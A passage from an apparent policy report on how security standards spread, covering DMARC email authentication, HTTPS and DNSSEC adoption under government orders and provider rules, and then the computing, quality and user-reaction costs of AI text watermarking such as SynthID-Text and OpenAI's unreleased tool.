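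Scans of popular websites overstate DMARC adoption. Hureau, Bayer and colleagues scanned 280.3 million active domains for *Spoofed Emails* (2024), presented at the Passive and Active Measurement conference. Of these, 15.9 million, between 5% and 6%, had a DMARC record, according to the summary in APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024). That share had grown by about 30% in a year, and the share of records at "none" had fallen from 67.7% in 2022 to 55.5% in 2023. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found records on 3% of domains, about half of them at "none". Two counts made at roughly the same time thus put the share of records at "none" at 50% and 67.7%, so a difference between scans of different samples is not good evidence of a trend.

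The fall that Hureau and colleagues measured came mostly from new adopters who started with stricter policies, as owners who already had a record seldom changed it. Of the domains that did move from "none" to "reject", 70% had listed no address for reports the year before, so most of these owners weren't following the careful route. About 29,000 records listed a placeholder such as "address@yourdomain.com" as the report address, presumably because someone had copied the example from instructions without changing it.

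### A government order: BOD 18-01

On 16 October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 to federal civilian agencies. The directive, published as *BOD 18-01* by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, gave them 90 days to put SPF and DMARC records on all their main domains, with a DMARC policy of at least "none" and an address for reports. They had one year from the date of the directive to move to "reject", according to the Center for Internet Security's *DHS Issues Binding Operational Directive on Enhancing Email and Web Security*. These deadlines followed the same order of steps that careful domain owners use.

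Most of the published counts come from companies that sell email security, and they disagree.

| Vendor | Had a record in October 2017 | Had a record at the October 2018 deadline | Met the final requirement at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agari | 18% | 85% | 74% |
| Proofpoint | 20% | 74% | 60.5% |
| Valimail | no figure | no figure | 57% |

The Agari figures come from Agari's *Twenty-Five Percent of Email "From" U.S. Federal Agencies is Fraudulent or High-Risk* and from Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). The others come from Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* and from Valimail. The figures differ partly because the firms counted different domains. Agari found 851 of 1,144 domains at "reject", while Valimail tracked 1,315 domains. Using Valimail's total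 would lower Agari's rate from 74% to 65%, closing about half the gap between the two firms' rates.

All the vendors found a very large rise, and its timing fits the deadlines. Anderson's *DMARC Adoption by Federal Agencies Increases 38% in 30 Days* reports Agari's figures for the share with a record: 34% one month after the directive and 47% by 18 December. Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018) puts the share at 53% on the day of the first deadline in January. Full compliance rose from 50% to 57% in the first half of October 2018, as the last deadline arrived. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) starts from a lower baseline of about 14% and puts adoption at over 91% within eighteen months and over 99% eventually.

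Some of the increase might have happened without the directive. An audit of the most prominent federal sites, published by the Internet Society, found DMARC records on 20% of them in May 2016 and May 2017, but on 38% in October 2017. Several agencies had evidently started adding records before the directive could have had much effect. But from May to October 2017, the share of sites at "quarantine" or "reject" rose only from 11% to 14%. An existing trend could explain part of the rise in records, but it could hardly explain the rise in "reject" from under 10% of federal domains to well over half in a year.

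In mid-2018, 67% of the Fortune 500 still had no DMARC policy, according to Agari figures in MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. By July, only 19% of federal domains had none, according to the Agari count in eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* (2018). Companies are only a rough control group for federal agencies because they run different systems and answer to different people, but they faced much the same forgers and heard the same sales pitches.

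The directive probably caused most of the change, but many of the domains were easy to switch. At that point 52% of federal domains were at "reject", the setting that instructs other servers to refuse forgeries, and 66% of those did not send email, so their owners had no legitimate mail to lose. Only about 18% of federal domains both sent email and were at "reject". The order worked first on the non-mail domains, which have no tipping point in Hu and colleagues' model, because compliance there took so little effort.

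DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), a vendor count from February 2026, covers both .gov domains and those of American universities, which the directive does not bind. DMARC records were more common among .edu domains (84.0%) than .gov domains (76.4%), but about 33% of .gov domains were at "reject", against about 18% of .edu domains. State and local governments also use .gov, and the directive doesn't bind them either, so the comparison probably understates the directive's effect.

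### The mailbox providers' rules

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%. The post, published on 3 October 2023, also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo backed the plan. The rules took effect in February 2024 and also cover spam complaints and easy unsubscribing.

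A bulk sender to Gmail must set up both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in its From line must match the SPF domain or the DKIM domain. It must also have a DMARC record, but a policy of "none" is enough. A domain that qualifies as a bulk sender once keeps that status permanently.

Google enforced the rules gradually. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported that Google began with temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant mail and planned to start rejecting some of it in April 2024. Proofpoint (2025) explains that the providers were afraid of blocking legitimate mail. In November 2025 Google stepped up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections, but kept the underlying requirements the same.

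The penalties still vary by requirement. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists rejection or delivery to spam as the penalty for mail that lacks SPF and DKIM or whose From line doesn't match. In the same table, the only penalty for a missing DMARC record is losing Google's help with delivery problems. The list of error codes includes a temporary slowdown for a missing record but no permanent rejection. The DMARC requirement therefore has the weakest penalty, although it is the one that lets a domain's owner stop others from forging its name.

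According to Google's figures for 2024, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays these figures from a Forbes report. If the first two figures cover the same period, senders still sent roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages. The message counts are more relevant than counts of domains because they weight each sender by how much mail it sends. But they are a before-and-after comparison by the company that made the rule, and some of the fall could be a continuation of the earlier decline.

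Vendors also saw a jump in DMARC records. Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC* reports that valid records rose 60% in two months around the deadline. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counts 2.32 million new adopters among 72.85 million domains between 1 February and 18 December 2024, more than double the pace of 2023. At the 2023 pace, fewer than half of them would have adopted DMARC in that period. The providers' rules are the obvious cause of the other million or more adoptions.

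This estimate is crude because the rules applied to every bulk sender on the same date, and smaller senders differ from them in too many ways to serve as a comparison group. Google could compare domains that send slightly more than 5,000 messages a day with domains that send slightly fewer, but outsiders can't because DNS records don't show how much mail a domain sends.

Microsoft adopted similar requirements in May 2025. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4% in a nearly straight line, with no spike after Microsoft's rule or around Google's move to permanent rejection. Most senders that Microsoft could affect had presumably already complied with Google's rule. If so, the first large gatekeeper to act had most of the effect, at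 least on popular domains.

### Records that block nothing

The most recent counts differ in their samples and in what they treat as enforcement.

| Count | Domains scanned | Have a DMARC record | Records at "quarantine" or "reject" | All scanned domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 (academic) | 100,000 most popular | 56% | 49% | 27% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 (vendor) | 5.5 million | 30% | 42% | 13% |
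| Berezin, July 2026 (industry) | 1 million most popular | 46% | 47% | 22% |
| Chenard, August 2026 (vendor) | 99,300 of the most popular | 58% | 64% | 37% |

The last two rows are from *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) and *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026). Berezin works for a marketing firm but uses a university-run archive of DNS records. Chenard runs a company that sells email authentication, and reports a much higher enforcement figure than the academic one from Länge and colleagues, whose sample is almost the same size. They count a domain as unprotected if its policy leaves made-up subdomains open to forgery, and their scan is sixteen months older, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

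Differences in domain popularity affect measured adoption more than any difference in method. DMARCguard found records on 62.5% of the 10,000 busiest domains, twice the rate for its full list. An adoption figure for "the internet" therefore depends heavily on how far down the popularity ranking the survey goes.

On three of the four counts, at least half of the records do not block forged mail. *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* (Tatang et al., 2021) found almost 75% of records among popular domains at "none" before the providers' rules. The proportion has improved since then, but it may have stopped improving, since Berezin finds that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days to mid-July 2026. The number of enforcing domains can still rise while their share falls, because each new record at "none" lowers the share. About 22% of the top million domains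 now enforce a policy, whereas only 5.1% had a record of any kind in January 2018.

"None" is a sensible place to start, so a domain at "none" is not necessarily a shallow adopter. If its record includes an address for reports, the domain's owner may be preparing to tighten the policy. Without one, the record blocks no mail and gives the owner no information. Berezin found that the most common record in the top million was a bare "none" with no address for reports, which 58,064 domains had published word for word. Another 32,682 had the same record without its final semicolon. Together they make up one record in five.

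New adopters are more likely than older ones to have a record with an unprotective policy and no address for reports. Of the domains that published their first valid record during Länge and colleagues' study, 31% had such a record, compared with 15.5% of the records that already existed in April 2025. The only advantage Länge and colleagues see in such a record is that having one may satisfy Google, Yahoo and Microsoft.

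Domain owners who collect reports are slow to act on them. In April 2025, 19,625 domains had an unprotective policy with reports switched on. By December, about 11% of them had moved to a policy that covers all their failing mail. At that pace, half of them would take nearly four years to do so. In the same eight months, 185 domains went from no record to "quarantine" and back to no record, probably because their owners had started to lose legitimate mail.

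The two interventions differ most in what they required. Federal agencies had to reach "reject" by a fixed date, and most did. Bulk senders had to publish a record at "none", and many did only that. Some of this difference must come from who the adopters were, since a government can give orders to its own agencies and many of their domains sent no mail. Still, the providers' experience gives little reason to expect adopters to go beyond a rule's minimum requirement on their own.

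The providers' rules also protect people against large forged campaigns. Sending the forged uscis.gov message to 5,000 Gmail users would break Google's requirement that the From line match the authenticated domain, whatever policy uscis.gov had published. A criminal who sent it to fifty people would fall below the threshold for that requirement, so protection would depend largely on uscis.gov's policy and Gmail's own filters.

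It is harder to tell whether any of this has reduced fraud. The FBI received 21,489 complaints of business email compromise in 2023, with losses of $2.9 billion, and 21,442 in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion. The totals barely changed, although the providers' rules took effect in between. But the category includes fraud from hacked accounts and lookalike domains, which can pass all three checks, so complaints could stay level even if forgery of real domains had fallen sharply.

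## Measurements of web encryption, 1995 to 2026

Web encryption has spread much further than email authentication. At least about 97% of the public web pages that people open in Chrome now arrive encrypted, whereas only about a fifth of the million most popular domains publish instructions for other servers to stop forged mail. Web encryption also has a more detailed record of adoption, because browser makers can count the pages people open.

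### What HTTPS protects

HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends pages as plain text. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi can read a page on its way to the browser and change it, and so can any internet provider along the route. HTTPS prevents both and confirms that the browser has reached the site it asked for. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, call these protections confidentiality, integrity and server authentication. A visit works like this:

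1. The browser contacts the server and names the site it wants.
2. The server sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check who controls a name, has signed it.
3. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date. If one of them is wrong, it shows a full-page error.
4. The server proves that it holds the private key that matches the certificate. The two sides then agree on a fresh key and encrypt everything that follows.

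An eavesdropper can still often see which site someone is visiting, though not which page. A certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest, because a criminal who registers a lookalike name does control that name and can get a certificate for it. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites had certificates by 2019.

### Why shops and banks went first

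Netscape, which made an early web browser, designed HTTPS in the mid-1990s so that people could safely send credit card numbers to online shops. In July 1995 Netscape charged $1,495 for its basic server software and $5,000 for a version that could handle cards securely, according to *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018). A shop could recover that money by selling to customers who would otherwise have been afraid to buy, and Visa and Mastercard later insisted on encryption anyway. Banks similarly wanted to keep thieves out of accounts. Newspapers and hobby forums had no such reason to pay. In 2005 one advice page told people simply to use a different password on forums than at their bank.

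In the mid-2000s, three of the five largest US banks put login boxes on unencrypted home pages and encrypted the password only when the customer submitted it. An attacker who altered the page in transit could have sent the password elsewhere, so even the firms with the most to lose had adopted encryption only superficially.

Large websites held back mainly because encryption made pages slower. Google offered encryption as an option throughout Gmail in 2008 and made it the default in January 2010. That October a programmer released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let anyone take over the Facebook or Twitter accounts of people on the same Wi-Fi. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later but did not make it the default until July 2013.

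### What a small site needed before 2015

According to Aas and colleagues, the five largest certificate authorities in 2015 charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single name and $766 for one covering all of a domain's subdomains. A site owner had to generate a key, fill in a request, prove control of the name, pay, sometimes wait for days, and then work out how to install the certificate. Installation alone often took an administrator over an hour. The owner had to repeat the process every year or so, and about 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were set up correctly, and that about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not open the site.

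Browsers made this worse by showing a full-page error for a site with an expired certificate but no warning for a site with no encryption. A small business that adopted HTTPS and forgot to renew its certificate could therefore lose customers it would have kept if it had never adopted HTTPS.

Site owners faced two further obstacles they could not control. Originally a server had to choose a certificate before it knew which of its sites the visitor wanted, so each encrypted site needed its own numerical address. An extension called SNI removed the problem, but only for visitors whose devices supported it, and Android versions without it still had a 41% share in July 2013. The other obstacle was advertising. Browsers block or flag unencrypted parts of an encrypted page, so a newspaper that carried ads and trackers from dozens of companies could not easily switch until those companies had. This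 is a coordination problem like Example B.

### The pushes, in order

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, reveals mass surveillance of internet traffic |
| August 2014 | Google starts to give encrypted sites a small advantage in its search ranking |
| June 2015 | The White House budget office tells federal agencies to encrypt all their public websites by the end of 2016 |
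| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public with free, automated certificates |
| From about 2015 | Browsers reserve powerful new features for encrypted sites |
| January 2017 | Chrome labels unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they ask for passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | Chrome extends the label to unencrypted pages on which people type anything |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every unencrypted page |
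| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site |

Snowden's disclosures changed opinion mostly among technical people. According to *History of HTTPS Usage*, they had previously used encryption only for payments and logins, but many now thought every page should have it. Google called the ranking advantage it gave encrypted sites "a very lightweight signal". The browser features reserved for encrypted sites were more useful to developers, since they included access to the camera and microphone and the scripts that let a site work offline.

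Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting them. A program on the owner's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, usually to put a particular file at a given address on the site. If the file appears, the owner evidently controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate in the same automatic exchange. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewals. Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded the service, argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other, because nobody could afford to give away millions of certificates that staff had to check by hand.

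The "Not secure" label was a mild penalty. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) concede in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook the label, and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. Chrome also never shows it for many unencrypted connections, because they last only an instant before redirecting to another address. The warning that Google finished rolling out in October 2026 appears before the browser connects. It covers only public sites, users can click past it or turn it off, and Chrome doesn't repeat it for unencrypted sites they visit regularly.

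Google could not easily have done this earlier. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), which announced the plan, reported a trial on a small share of Chrome users in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have interrupted people constantly. Mozilla's Firefox browser has had a strict mode of this kind for years, but *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about two million people have ever switched it on, and that about a third of them switched it off again. A browser that warned users much more often than its competitors would have risked losing them, so the gatekeepers faced a first-mover penalty of their own. They could strengthen their warnings only as the number of unencrypted sites fell.

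Now that nearly every site depends on a certificate, browser makers can set detailed conditions. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate comes from an authority that uses a particular kind of key. Affected sites have a little over three months to replace their certificates.

### How much browsing is encrypted

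Browser makers measure adoption mainly by the share of page loads that use HTTPS. This share depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues describe two people who run the same search on an encrypted search engine and read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is encrypted. Bob reads each result in the same window and goes back to the search page in between, so about half of his page loads are encrypted.

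The choice of what to count matters as much. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the US were encrypted. The figure was 77% when movements within a page, such as a click on a friend's name in Facebook, were also counted, and 76% when measured by time spent. Encrypted browsing also fell at weekends and over Christmas, probably because people visited fewer work sites. A difference of a few points between two reports therefore means little unless both used the same method.

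Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web* explains that Chrome's figures come from users who share usage statistics. Firefox's come from a similar programme. The rise in encryption is far too large for such details of measurement to explain. *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) gives Chrome's figures for the year before its "Not secure" label covered every unencrypted page.

| When | Browser | Page loads over HTTPS | Source |
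|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox | under 30% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| 2015 | Chrome | about 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| October 2017 | Chrome | 64% on Android, over 75% on Mac | Schechter |
| 2019 | Chrome | 72–95%, depending on platform | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Chrome | about 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Firefox | 92% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |

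Firefox appears to lag behind Chrome, but most of the gap comes from pages on private networks, such as a home router's settings page. Public authorities cannot issue a certificate for an address like 192.168.0.1 because thousands of networks use the same one. Kerschbaumer and colleagues collected data from over 140 million Firefox users for four weeks in early 2025 and found that 92.1% of page loads were encrypted, 5.5% went to local addresses and 2.4% were ordinary unencrypted pages. Excluding local addresses raises the encrypted share to about 97.5%. Thompson and colleagues made the same correction for Chrome and got nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Mac and Android. Before the correction, the Linux figure was 84%, below the range they give for 2020.

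The averages hide large differences between countries. In the Firefox data, 98% of page loads in Denmark were encrypted, but only 55% in Myanmar and 51% in Sudan. Chrome's figures have barely changed since about 2020, which is one reason Google gives for the 2026 warning. Without new pressure, the remaining sites seemed likely to stay unencrypted.

### How many sites offer it

People spend most of their time on a few very large websites, so page loads reveal little about small ones. To measure those, researchers try to connect to every site on a long list. Felt and colleagues found that, among the top million sites ranked by the web traffic company Alexa, the share that offered HTTPS rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017. The share that used it by default, by redirecting visitors from the unencrypted version, rose only from 5% to 10%. The sites that offered HTTPS but didn't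 use it by default had obtained a certificate and set it up, yet anyone who typed their names into a browser normally got the unencrypted page. Many sites had therefore adopted HTTPS only shallowly, much like the many email domains at "none".

Only 3% of the top million sites also sent browsers a standing instruction never to use the unencrypted version, which protects returning visitors from an attacker who blocks the redirect.

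Popular sites were well ahead. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned the top million in August 2017 and found valid HTTPS on 60% of the top 10,000 sites and 45% of the rest. They expected newer sites to do better, since HTTPS had become easier, but a site's age turned out to be almost useless as a predictor. So did the date of its last update and its server software. The company that hosted the site was more informative:

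| Host of sites outside the top 10,000 | Sites with valid HTTPS | What the host offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 81% | Free and automatic |
| OVH | 49% | Free and automatic |
| GoDaddy | 24% | An extra fee on most plans |
| Owner's own servers | 25% | Owner does the work |

Mirian and colleagues signed up as ordinary customers to see what each host offered. Their comparison supports the idea that site owners accept encryption when someone else does the work, but doesn't prove it. Security-minded owners may choose Cloudflare in the first place, and HTTPS adoption was much lower among OVH's customers, who had what looks like the same offer. If the 20 largest hosts of less popular sites had moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among those sites would have risen to 69%.

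### What caused the rise

The rise began before Chrome's labels. Google tracks 100 leading sites other than its own, and the number that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 in February 2016 to 37 that October, 44 in February 2017 and 71 in October 2017. The increase averaged about 1.7 sites a month in the first year and 3.4 a month in the next eight months. The faster period began just after Chrome's first labels, which is some evidence that they worked. However, Google had announced in September 2016 that it would eventually label every unencrypted site, so some owners may have switched early. Others may have wanted the reserved features, which Felt and colleagues consider one of the main reasons that top sites switched.

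Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either, because Chrome introduced the labels everywhere at once. In the year to October 2017, the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome on Windows rose from 31% to 55% in Japan and from 59% to 73% in the US. Schechter attributes Japan's increase to large sites such as Rakuten and Yahoo Japan adopting HTTPS. A few companies' decisions could therefore account for much of the difference between the two countries.

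Let's Encrypt increased the number of encrypted sites much more than the amount of encrypted browsing. By January 2019 it had issued certificates for 223 million names, and most sites that used it were new to HTTPS. But in September 2019 its certificates secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox, because the most popular sites bought theirs elsewhere. The share of Chrome page loads that used HTTPS had risen by about 40 percentage points since 2015. Connections and page loads are different measures, but the gap is so wide that most of the rise in encrypted browsing must have come from sites with other certificates. Despite competition from a free service, prices at the five largest paid authorities were the same or higher in 2019.

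Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that Let's Encrypt's free certificates were, in its first year, already reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market, where a certificate could cost more than the hosting. About half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a plug-in for cPanel, a control panel that many hosting companies give their customers. But *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) reports that only 54% of the domains that had obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt were using it.

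The federal order's effect is hard to assess from these data because federal sites are too small a part of the web to have moved the overall figures much. Agencies don't seem to have fully complied by the order's deadline, since the October 2017 directive on email authentication also gave them 120 days to move any remaining public sites to HTTPS.

The best evidence about warnings comes from a randomised trial, though it covered sites with faulty encryption, not missing encryption. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) report that in March 2018 they emailed the owners of about 21,000 sites with problems such as outdated settings, but not the owners of about 8,000 similar sites. The emails made owners roughly 25% to 56% more likely to fix some of the problems. But few owners in any group fixed them, so fewer than one in ten acted because of the emails.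 The wording and language of the emails made no detectable difference.

Zeng and colleagues ran a second trial on 715 sites with certificates from Symantec, whose checks had proved unreliable. Chrome and Firefox were about to show full-page warnings on such sites. About 88% of the owners had replaced their certificates within 40 days, whether or not they got an email. The prospect of warnings therefore seems to have been much more effective than advice. However, Zeng and colleagues did not randomise the warnings, which also came with a large publicity campaign. These owners had also already paid for HTTPS once and only needed a new certificate, a much smaller job than a shop with no encryption faced in 2014.

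No study in this literature isolates the effect of cheaper certificates, browser labels or official rules on first adoption. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list free certificates, reserved features and search ranking as likely causes of the doubling between 2016 and 2019, but do not say which mattered most. The timing suggests that different measures influenced different sites. Large companies could already afford certificates, so concern about surveillance, new features and the prospect of a label better explain their decisions. Small sites mostly needed a host that would set up encryption for them. The labels may have persuaded some hosts to do so, since their customers would now complain about being marked "Not secure", but nobody has measured how many.

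### DNSSEC, which browsers never required

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's domain name system, had more official supporters than HTTPS but was much less widely adopted. When someone types a site's name, their device asks a server called a resolver for the matching numerical address. An attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor to a different machine. With DNSSEC, the owner of the name signs the records, and the resolver rejects any answer with a bad signature. Engineers published the first version in 1997. The US government told its agencies to adopt it in 2008, and the operators of the top level of the domain name system signed their own records in 2010. By 2024, fewer than 5% of .com names had signatures, and only about a third of internet users had a resolver that checked them.

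Critics argue that DNSSEC stalled because it offers too little to sites that already use HTTPS. If a forged DNS answer sends a bank's customer to an impostor's server, the browser shows an error because the impostor has no valid certificate for the bank's domain name. DNSSEC also encrypts nothing, so eavesdroppers can learn as much with it as without it.

The critics have a good point, but DNSSEC still has some value. Let's Encrypt and other authorities rely on DNS when they check who controls a name, so an attacker who can forge DNS answers may be able to get a real certificate for someone else's site. Aas and colleagues describe this as an unsolved weakness. DNSSEC signatures would block forged answers, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who diverts the traffic itself. Email authentication depends on DNS in the same way.

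These benefits are modest, and a mistake can take a whole site offline. When the workplace messaging company Slack tried to turn on DNSSEC in September 2021, some of its users could not reach it for about a day. An owner who never signs avoids this risk and faces no penalty. Browsers do not check the signatures or warn when they are missing, so visitors can't tell a signed name from an unsigned one.

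DNSSEC lacked both a large private benefit and a gatekeeper, so comparing it with HTTPS can't show which absence mattered more. The organisations that run .nl and .se, the Dutch and Swedish domains, gave discounts for signed names, and by 2017 about half the names in each were signed, compared with about 1% in .com. The companies that sell domain names did most of the signing for their customers, much as web hosts did with certificates. This suggests that a small payment to these companies could get names signed even when owners were indifferent, without any warning or order. The signatures still didn't help visitors whose resolvers ignored them.

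## Surveys and experiments on what marking costs a firm

Domain owners who put off email authentication and encryption mostly worried about lost mail, extra work and slow pages. An AI firm that marks its text has different worries. In Example A, marking cost a firm 2 directly and put customers worth 10 at risk. Both numbers were invented, and whether the firms faced a dilemma depended on the second. The real costs are computing, any loss of quality in the text, users who leave, and the lower regard people may have for writing once they know a machine produced it.

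### Computing cost

In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, a research chief at Google's AI laboratory and co-author of the SynthID-Text paper, argued that a sophisticated watermark is useless if a firm can't run it on everything its models write. SynthID-Text meets that condition easily, adding 0.57% to the time per token in tests by Dathathri and colleagues, against 0.26% and 0.28% for two competing watermarks. The watermark adds the same amount of work whatever the model's size, so it takes up a smaller share of the total computation on larger models.

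Speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a chatbot, complicates watermarking. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to watermark this process. One keeps the mark at full strength but may slow the service down, while the other keeps the speed but may make the mark harder to detect. When they tested the fast version with a small model that drafted three tokens at a time, the large model accepted about as many drafted tokens as it did without a mark. A firm can therefore avoid nearly all of the extra computing if it is willing to use a somewhat weaker mark.

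The European Commission paid an independent expert to compare the available methods. The result, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), rates five methods on two five-point scales.

| Method | Computing cost | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Limited | Mild, and readers can't perceive it |
| Structural marking (a weaker mark, suited to models that anyone can download) | Moderate | Mild, and readers can't perceive it |
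| Signed metadata | Negligible | None |
| Logging (the firm keeps a copy of everything its model writes) | Moderate | None |
| Software that guesses from the text alone whether AI wrote it | Limited | None |

"Limited" is the second-lowest grade, and means that marking and checking a text together take less computation than running the text through the model once. The grades are Puccetti's judgement of the literature, not new measurements, but they agree with Google's timings. Metadata, the method that needs the least computation, is also the easiest to remove.

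### Output quality

Google's evidence on quality comes mainly from a live trial on about 20 million Gemini responses. Google sent a random fraction of queries to a marked version of the model and the same number to an unmarked one. Among users who rated a response, the share who gave a thumbs-up was 0.01% higher for marked responses, and the share who gave a thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Every rating is one or the other, so the two differences should be the same size, and the mismatch presumably comes from rounding.

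The trial's power depends on the number of clicks, not the number of responses. Suppose 1% of responses drew a click and 80% of the clicks were thumbs-up. Each version would then have about 100,000 clicks, and chance alone could easily move the difference between their thumbs-up shares by 0.35 percentage points in either direction. Google could then have missed the effect of a mark that turned one thumbs-up in 500 into a thumbs-down, though a loss of that size would hardly matter to the firm.

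Outsiders cannot repeat a trial on Gemini's users, so Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller trial and published its data. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side for 3,000 questions that need an explanation of several sentences. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The marked models also did as well as the unmarked ones on automated benchmarks.

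In both human trials, people judged answers one at a time or in pairs, so neither trial could detect the one loss that Dathathri and colleagues report, which is that marked answers to the same question resemble each other more than unmarked answers do. When a marked model has just written "today was cold and", it gets the same bits for "grey" and "overcast" in every conversation, as long as the firm keeps the same key. If the two words are equally likely, two unmarked answers that reach this point will differ in their next word half the time. With thirty rounds of the tournament, the rule for updating the probabilities implies that two marked answers will differ less than one time in ten. A user who asks for a single weather report won't notice this, but might when asking for twenty versions of a slogan.

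A firm can reduce this effect by having its software store the four-token contexts from its recent responses and leave repeats unmarked, but this adds computation and makes the mark harder to detect. The stronger form of SynthID-Text is easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text. A firm can therefore keep the loss of quality close to zero only if it accepts limits on what its detector can find.

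In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. According to Rijo, OpenAI also reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. In 2024, OpenAI had described an earlier text watermark as effective even against paraphrasing, which seems inconsistent with the 17% result. The two watermarks may differ, or OpenAI may have meant lighter paraphrasing.

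Despite these limits, people objected on grounds of quality. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) describes an argument that followed Anthropic's announcement in August 2026. The technology writer John Gruber held that a tool should not sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or meaning to hide clues about where a text came from. Many readers pushed back. Some asked how anyone would define quality, let alone measure it, and others argued that there is no loss at all.

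Gruber's principle counts against the stronger form of SynthID-Text. It applies much less to the form Google uses, because an unmarked model also picks between "grey" and "overcast" at random, and there is no reason to think its random picks are better than picks made with the key. Puccetti still grades watermarks one step below the top, because not every watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Some users will object to a hidden mark even if they accept that they could never notice it. Google's trial can't measure that objection, because it compared ratings of the text, not opinions of the mark.

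### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had good evidence about that kind of objection by the spring of 2023. According to its case study for the Partnership on AI, a group that publishes guidelines on AI-generated media, it hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarks. Its watermarking tool grew out of work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents and people familiar with the project, that the watermark had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI's staff had argued over it for roughly two years. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with the project told the paper. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the main passages of the *Journal*'s report.

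According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". The condition matters more than the number, because almost any watermark can reach 99.9% on a long enough text. The figure also means little without the false positive rate, and it doesn't show that a teacher could rely on the detector for a two-page essay that a student had edited.

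Quality was not the obstacle. OpenAI had found that the watermark did not make ChatGPT's writing worse, according to BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024). The documents described two surveys from April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release:

- In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. This may be the 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study.
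- In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection would lead to false accusations. Almost three in ten said that if ChatGPT marked its text while a competitor left its own unmarked, they would use ChatGPT less.

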